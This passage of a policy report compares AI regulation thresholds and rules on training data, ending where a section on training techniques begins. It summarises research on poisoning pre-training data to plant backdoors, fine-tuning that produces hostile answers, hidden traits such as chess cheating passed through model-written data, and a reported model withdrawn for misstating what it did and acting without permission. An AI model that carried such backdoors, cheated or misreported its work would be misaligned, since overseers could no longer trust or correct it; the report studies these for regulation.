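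The simpler remedy is to move the threshold, but the direction depends on its purpose. If it should mark a fixed level of ability, it has to fall by a factor of three each year, which would take the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in three years. If it should mark the frontier, it has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about fourfold a year by Heim and Koessler's figures. It would then reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, more than 1,700 times the threshold for a fixed level of ability.

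The definition of high-impact capabilities commits the EU to the second purpose, since it refers to the most advanced models of the day. Setting a threshold at the frontier is a sensible way to learn early about new abilities. But the threshold stops covering models once worth examining when others overtake them, though they are no less dangerous. Heim and Koessler would accept this where experience shows such models to be harmless, or where society has learned to cope with them. They regard the rate of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold would need to fall. Their view seems reasonable for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to repair their systems, but less so for biological weapons, where a better defence may take years to build.

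### How many models cross the line

In mid-2024 no more than ten models exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In April 2026 Luca Bertuzzi reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the threshold as a product of 2023 technology and notes that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and national governments. An earlier report, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), names France and Germany as pressing for a higher threshold to relieve their own firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relied on an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's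 priorities for the year. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of July 2026.

By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, the frontier would have reached roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026, so most new frontier models would now be over the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations must catch far more models than the American threshold or the EU's higher one, because a training run of that size would have cost only about $70,000 at 2024 prices.

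Critics can fairly argue that, as more models exceed the upper threshold, it no longer singles out the most advanced ones. A regulator with dozens of notifications to process will give each one less attention, and a provider whose model is two years behind the leaders has to argue for an exemption case by case. Some critics conclude that regulators should drop the proxy and test every model's capabilities.

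The reply is that having no threshold would cost small firms more. The price of thorough testing depends mainly on how many dangers the tests cover and how hard the testers try, and only a little on the model's size. Suppose the tests cost $500,000. That adds about 7% for a company that has spent $7 million on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is seven times the cost of the run for a company that has spent $70,000 on 10²³ FLOP. The second company would probably abandon the model or move it out of the regulator's reach, and in most cases the tests would have found nothing. A threshold that has drifted too low burdens a few dozen firms and can be raised, whereas having no threshold would burden everyone who trains a model, unless the tests were cheap enough for small developers to run routinely.

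## Covering the developer instead of the model

A compute threshold covers a company because of one of its models. A rule can instead cover a company because of its size, and then govern everything it builds. American regulators already treat many banks and insurers this way. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes doing the same with the largest AI developers. The proposal covers only new risks from the most advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. It leaves out narrow software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces.

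### Why the company might be the better target

Their argument begins with the pace of change. In the autumn of 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The smaller model was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

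Ball and Ramakrishnan also list difficult questions about counting compute. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does running it count as training? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, should the rule also apply to a cheap model built on that design? The European Commission has settled some such questions, but each American state could settle them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay under the threshold. Frontier firms and their budgets change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

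Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method from a careless developer and build its own models with it. An insider might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a powerful autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be far more dangerous together than apart, so the risk depends on how the company guards them and whether it lets them interact.

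Regulating only the models that tests show to be dangerous would avoid proxies, but it would discourage developers from testing, because a developer that found no danger would have no obligations. The public currently depends on large developers for much of this testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulation shouldn't depend on dangers already being known, because its main purpose now is to find out what they are. Their objection is weaker if an outside evaluator runs the tests, though someone still has to decide which models it tests.

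Some supporters of regulating developers compare them with banks rather than drug makers. A drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison fits a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps altering, but it fits an open-weight model poorly because the developer can't alter it after release.

Their sample trigger covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they take no position on how strict the duties should be. They show how covering companies would simplify reporting. A law that requires a report on each new model must define "new", which is hard when developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. A law that covers companies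 could instead require regular reports on any dangerous capability the developer has found in anything it is training, storing or running, with extra reports on major decisions in between.

### Four cases that test the argument

Suppose a firm with 30 employees trains a model that can help someone design a virus. By the estimates in the previous section, performance that took a $70 million training run in 2024 may cost about $1 million by 2027, a thousandth of the sample trigger, so the rule would miss this firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They reply that the companies at the frontier would still pose risks, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Both points are fair, but neither helps a regulator find the small firm. For a harm such as a biological weapon, the danger depends on whether a model passes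 a certain level of ability, and a company's budget becomes a worse guide to that every year.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation), Maldonado instead wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. That definition could cover the small firm's model. But it would again reward developers for not testing for those capabilities, unless the government or someone else independent of the developer did the testing.

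A large developer might instead divide its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already handles this trick in other fields, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and that it would be conspicuous in an industry with so few firms. This seems right for shell companies, but a genuine spin-off is harder to address. If a developer sells a powerful model to independent owners who spend little on research, the model is as dangerous as before but its new owners fall under the threshold. An early text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, had a clause on developers that transfer full intellectual property rights in a frontier model to someone else. A duty attached to the model can pass to the buyer in this way, whereas under a spending test the buyer's duties depend on its own budget.

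Foreign developers can also exceed a spending threshold, but a US regulator may not be able to see their accounts, and fines have little effect on a company with no assets or customers in the United States. A compute threshold is just as hard to enforce against them, but outsiders can at least estimate the compute behind an open-weight model from its size and the amount of training data. They have no comparable formula for a private company's research budget.

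The last case is an open-weight model whose developer has closed down, leaving copies in use but no company to carry out the duties. A rule on developers can apply before release, while the company still exists. Once it has closed, the government would have to regulate the people who host or use the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. A model-based trigger would have the same problem, since it also needs someone to carry out the duties.

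### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have combined the two approaches. Their laws use a model's training compute to decide which developers have any duties, and the developer's revenue to decide which have the strictest ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such mixtures could be a sensible intermediate step.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (text from Counsel Stack). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

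New York's early text used a different test, based on compute spending. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. It exempted accredited universities for academic research. Maldonado reports that the original act also covered distilled models, and that the March 2026 amendments replaced both the $100 million floor and the distillation rule with California's language. She says Illinois SB 315 also matches that language.

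The three laws therefore cover essentially the same companies. Their requirements are also similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a published account of how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and only large developers have to write one.

The revenue test exempts smaller firms as more models pass the compute threshold. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But a laboratory funded by investors can spend billions on research while selling almost nothing, and if it keeps its best model for internal use, it may have no revenue at all. The strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a laboratory with too little revenue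 is exempt however much compute it uses. The laws also no longer cover the distilled models that New York first meant to include.

### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, adds a spending test. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, argued in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to substantial research investment would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

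Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers of developer. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It must keep a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously.

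The $1 billion figure averages about $333 million a year, a third of the Carnegie sample. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only work towards general-purpose models, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts all AI development, so a carmaker's work on driving software would count if the carmaker had also trained a frontier model. Spending on security and evaluation counts too, which gives a firm just under the threshold a slight reason to do less of both. The bill's definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that its parent owns directly might argue that it falls outside.

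The bill adopts the company test but still attaches many duties to individual models. A large developer's framework has to cover each of its frontier models, but it can leave out a capable small model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The cybersecurity requirement covers stolen weights but not stolen training methods, which were one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reasons for regulating companies. The Commerce Department would also have to define "substantial modification", which is much the same problem as deciding when a model is new.

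Officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The bill directs officials to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, yet those gains make dangerous abilities available below the existing thresholds. Outsiders could at least check the planned public register of large developers against public test results, as they could with the European Commission's list of systemic-risk models.

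Anthropic has offered Congress an alternative. The company confirmed in October 2026 that a draft bill circulating on Capitol Hill represents proposals from its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because either threshold is enough, a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing would fall within Anthropic's test, as it would within the Carnegie sample. It would escape the strictest state duties and both of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. If it never released its model, the FRONTIER Act would require little of it beyond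 reporting critical safety incidents.

### One firm under each test

A hypothetical firm with no affiliates has had revenue of $200 million a year for three years ($600 million in total) and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the training run would have cost about $140 million. The result also depends on the firm's research budget, so the table includes budgets of $250 million a year ($750 million over three years) and $400 million a year ($1.2 billion over three years).

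| Test | Line for the main or strictest duties | Result for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Outside on either budget |
| California, New York and Illinois | Model over 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue over $500 million | A frontier developer, with lighter duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Model over 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | Outside this tier at $250 million a year, inside at $400 million |
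| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Same model test, revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Outside on either budget |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large model, and either over $500 million a year from AI or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Outside on either budget |
| EU AI Act | Model over 10²⁵ FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties unless the firm rebuts the presumption |

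In Europe, the firm's model is 20 times over the threshold, and the firm's revenue doesn't matter. In the United States, the firm would have to publish a safety framework only if the FRONTIER Act became law and the firm's research budget were the larger of the two.

The result of New York's early test would have changed with the price of chips. At 2024 prices, the firm's $140 million run would have made it a large developer. If the cost of computation halves every 2.1 years, the same run would cost about $72 million two years later. The firm would then fall below the $100 million threshold unless it had trained other frontier models.

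### Sacks's objection to the 10²⁵ line

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, attacked Anthropic's draft bill on 17 October 2026. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

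Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier. At the prices already given, a run of that size now costs a few million dollars, which many start-ups can afford. Whether the bill would burden those start-ups depends on what else it requires for coverage. If it keeps the framework's financial test, it would not cover a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget, however large its model, so the low compute threshold would do little harm. If some duties apply to every developer above 10²⁵ operations, as the FRONTIER Act's lightest duties do above 10²⁶, Sacks has a much stronger case.

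Sacks had already argued in September that the frontier consists of two companies. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), published by the conservative news site Townhall, quotes him telling the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they hold a duopoly and should stop pretending they need evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier. He was arguing against a regulatory approval process, but his description of the industry fits a company test with a high threshold better than it fits any compute threshold.

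Anthropic's fullest public response to critics of the draft did not address the compute threshold. The blogger thezvi reproduces the response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In it, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered criticism on four points: overriding state law, the power to block a model, how severe a risk must be before the government can act, and whether the draft took account of that summer's incidents. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state law and was open to reconsidering the severity threshold.

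### Where the bills stand

Neither federal proposal had become law by late November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records that the House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could join a package eligible for a floor vote in December. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, with 11 cosponsors from both parties. December is therefore its last realistic chance in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed both chambers by then, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

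Anthropic's text is at an earlier stage. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another, a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override parts of the state laws on frontier models. Until Congress passes one of these bills, the $500 million revenue test in the three states remains the main way American law separates developers with light duties from those with strict ones.

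## Regulating training data

Compute, revenue and research spending help a regulator decide which developers to watch, but they don't show what a model has learned. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in how accurately they answer questions about viruses if one developer removed virology papers from the training data.

How well a rule on training data works depends on how the data makes a model dangerous. The text may contain hazardous knowledge, or an outsider may have planted documents in it. Training on a narrow set of examples, such as faulty code, may change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Text written by one model may pass that model's traits on to another, even though a reader would find no trace of them in the text.

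### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter removed every pre-training document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried a less strict version, in which a classifier (a small model that sorts documents) checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

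The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two sets of questions about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on papers about those topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge only after pre-training. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor what users do with them.

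O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with finding good data, since the project that supplied their papers had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They also measured knowledge with questions about harmless but related biology, in models far weaker than frontier models. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

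#### Supplying the information later

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave their filtered models abstracts of biology papers that contained the answers, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

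How much this matters depends on how accessible the information is. If a search engine can find it, a person could look it up without the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. If it isn't public, most users have nothing to supply. The objection is most serious for information that is public but scattered or hard to understand, because a capable model could gather and explain it. A company that keeps its weights private could even use this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for scientists it has vetted.

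#### Losing useful science

Filtering training data with a keyword list removes vaccine research along with anything dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep more of the harmless material by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology. Filtering also worked better as the models grew. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute, compared with about a 30th for document filtering.

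In the same experiment, the largest token-filtered models were about ten times less likely to answer ordinary health questions correctly. The researchers intended this, but a regulator who defined "dangerous biology" too broadly would get the same result by accident. Researchers also haven't settled on the best method. *DETER* (2026) tested a related technique, which trains a model against the unwanted text instead of leaving it out, and found that the knowledge was harder to restore when the technique was applied to whole documents rather than tokens. Its largest model had about a billion parameters, and the paper warns that its trends may not hold for truly hazardous abilities.

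A filtering rule should specify a result, such as low scores on a test of hazardous knowledge both before and after an attempt to retrain the model. A rule that specified keywords would soon be out of date, and developers could obey it without achieving much.

Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. If they are right, lawmakers could reasonably require developers to filter out weapons knowledge but should be wary of requiring the same for rudeness or prejudice.

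### Documents planted by outsiders

Developers take much of their pre-training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can exploit this to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular cue. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model.

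*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The larger models were trained on far more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens. One hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor at every model size. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016%, of the largest model's training data.

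This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that a backdoor planted in pre-training data can survive later training on clean data, and that ordinary capability tests don't reveal it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a subtler effect, in which planted comments made models favour one name over another. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

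The two studies planted different behaviours, which may explain their different results, and neither used a model near the frontier. Until someone tests this on such a model, a regulator shouldn't count on later training to remove a backdoor. The developer can reduce the risk by recording where each document came from and taking less from sites that anyone can edit, though taking less from those sites also means losing useful text.

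### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour that does not appear in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile answers, including some about harming people and taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

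Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports suggested. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven cases where it appeared in open-weight models, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

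The damage can also be easy to repair, or at least appear so. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model recovered within about 40 good examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then given 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard test, but misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when the researchers added instructions that resembled the coding task.

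An evaluator who doesn't know what was in the fine-tuning data may therefore test the model in the wrong setting. A single score can also mislead because two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave quite differently, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out in its comparison of eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets.

Developers have good reasons to use insecure code in training, for instance to teach a model to find flaws, so banning it would be clumsy. It would make more sense to require developers to keep their fine-tuning datasets, show them to evaluators and retest the model in settings that resemble the data.

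### Traits hidden in text written by models

Inspecting the data helps even less when another model wrote it. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of owls, generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, though the data never mentioned it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

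In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more worrying traits than a fondness for owls can pass the same way. They altered a teacher so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers or from teachers altered at random. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

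The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models, and failed in both directions. The cause of the effect is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. The main experiments by Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA to train the students, so they don't settle whether LoRA is the cause.

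If the danger lies in the source of the data rather than its visible content, a developer needs to know which model wrote each dataset. This is difficult because the web is now full of text by unidentified models. The problem is more manageable because the danger arises only when the two models share a base model. Unless it is built on a widely used open-weight model, a developer's new model is most likely to share a base with the developer's own earlier models, whose output the developer can log. A rule could therefore require records for data that a company generates or buys, but not for every scraped page, since nobody can trace them all. The same records would help an official check for distillation, which the section on compute described as a way to stay under a threshold.

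Software may eventually help too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer of hidden traits without harming the student model's performance. The demonstration used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too small a test to justify a legal requirement.

### Disclosure laws

The least demanding rules require developers to tell the public what data went into a model. The EU's AI Act requires a summary, and the European Commission's template for it includes the main datasets and the web domains from which the provider scraped the most data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic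 data.

These summaries help a publisher find out whether a developer used its articles, but they are less useful for safety. A list of large web domains would not reveal 250 planted documents, and a statement that a developer used synthetic data doesn't identify the model that generated it. Companies could easily disclose how they filter data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that although several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked.

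Publishing everything about the training data would be dangerous, because a list of the documents that a filter removed would show people with bad intentions what to read. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the text they had filtered out. A law could require a short public summary and a confidential file for the regulator. The file would contain the fine-tuning datasets, the filter's error rates and the names of the models that wrote any synthetic data. Developers would probably object that these are trade secrets, which is a good reason to withhold the file from the public but not from the regulator.

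Outsiders can sometimes detect a false or incomplete summary of training data. If a model reliably continues long passages from a source that its developer didn't list, that suggests the model was trained on it.

### China's limits on content

China regulates the content of training data. Its current standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration of services that could influence public opinion. The agency's companion standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), sets separate requirements for pre-training data and fine-tuning data.

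Before a company collects data from a source, it must take a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it cannot use the source. After collection, it must sample again and apply the same limit. It must also filter all the data before training. The prohibited content falls into 29 types, including inciting subversion of state power, ethnic hatred, several kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Knowledge of how to make weapons is not a separate type, so a corpus could meet the standard and still contain much of what O'Brien and colleagues removed.

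For each kind of data, such as text or images, assessors examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then examines at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass. Assessors also choose at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and look for records of when and where it obtained them. They check another 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection. For data the company bought, they review at least 10% of the transactions for contracts and assurances from the seller.

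This is the most detailed inspection procedure in any of the rules discussed here, and a company can tell in advance whether it will pass. But a source can be either a single web domain or an entire open dataset, so a wholly unacceptable domain that would fail by itself could pass as 3% of a larger collection. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures in a fast-moving and competitive industry.

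The standard doesn't rely on data alone. Companies must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors, and assessors test the models' answers.

### What a sample can find

A random sample of 4,000 items is enough to check trillions of tokens for common problems, because the sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the whole collection. Under the Chinese standard, a collection passes the manual check with up to 160 unacceptable items out of 4,000. If 5% of the collection were unacceptable, the assessors would expect to find 200 such items, and they would find 160 or fewer in only about 2 of every 1,000 samples.

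Rare documents are another matter. If a share *p* of all documents is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 15.6 billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. The table compares content that makes up 5% of those documents with 24,453 specialised papers, the size of the set that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, and with 250 planted documents. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model of this size, since the largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters.

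| Dangerous documents | Share of the collection | Chance that 4,000 items include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 5% | Practically certain | 59 |
| 24,453 | About 1 in 640,000 | 0.6% | 1.9 million |
| 250 | About 1 in 62 million | 0.006% | 187 million |

At one minute per document, a person would need more than 3 million hours to read 187 million documents, and would still have to recognise the planted one. A software check of a random tenth of the collection would cover about 25 of the 250 planted documents, but it could miss them because planted text need not look suspicious. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would make no visible difference to a pass rate calculated over 1.56 billion documents. A collection of this size with a 96% pass rate may still contain 624 million unacceptable documents. For rare and severe dangers, a single confirmed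 discovery should lead to a search of the whole collection, whatever the pass rate.

Such a search is feasible. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At the same speed, filtering 15.6 trillion tokens would take roughly six weeks, on a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train the model. An inspector could require the developer to scan everything this way, then check the scan by reading a sample of the documents it removed and a sample of those it kept. If a sample of 4,000 kept documents included nothing hazardous, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,300 kept documents were hazardous. That would be good evidence that the filter works in general, but nearly 12 million hazardous documents could still remain in the training data.

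The inspector couldn't find a trait hidden in number sequences by reading them, because each sequence looks normal, and would have to check which model wrote them. An expert can recognise insecure code but can't tell from the code whether a particular model will become hostile after training on it. A dishonest developer could also show the inspector a clean collection and train on a different one. To make that harder, a rule could require the developer to record a cryptographic fingerprint of every data file before training and keep logs of which files the training run used. The inspector should also choose which data to sample, since the developer could avoid the worst parts.

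### Controlling access to biological data

The rules described so far apply to developers after they have obtained the data. For a few dangerous datasets, a government could instead regulate whoever holds them. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, February 2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for handling certain biological data much as hospitals handle sensitive health records. The framework would keep most biological data open and protect only the narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter technical restrictions at the higher levels.

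The proposal could cover the specialised biological tools that compute thresholds tend to miss. A small laboratory could train such a tool with little compute, but not easily without the right measurements. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that supports such controls, says the data under consideration includes information about human pathogens that someone could use to train or fine-tune new biological models.

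Supporters usually propose managed access rather than a ban, so that the data holder checks who wants the data and why. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access partly as a benefit to science. American biological data is scattered across collections that don't work well together, and a common access system could make the data easier for approved researchers to use.

In a fast-moving outbreak, though, many researchers may need the restricted data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a scientist who admires the framework, suggests that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Laboratories that already had approval could have carried on, but a new team would have had to apply while the virus spread.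 A workable law would need short deadlines for decisions on applications, a way to open the data in an emergency, and someone with the authority to declare one.

Access controls work best on data that scientists have not yet produced, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. The controls also need cooperation between countries, since a foreign archive could publish similar measurements. A regulator could detect failure by looking for restricted data in public archives and by comparing biological tools trained only on open data with those trained on the restricted data. If both perform the dangerous tasks equally well, the controls are delaying legitimate research without preventing much.

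## Regulating training techniques

An inspector could approve every document in a company's pre-training data and still not know how the finished model will behave. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material by acting, and the developer chooses which actions to reward. Two companies could start from the same pre-trained model, use the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, and end up with one model that admits it couldn't finish a task and another that fakes the result.

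In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. According to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI kept the base model and hopes to build later models from it with more reinforcement learning, so it evidently thinks different training on the same base can correct these faults.

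### How a flawed score rewards cheating

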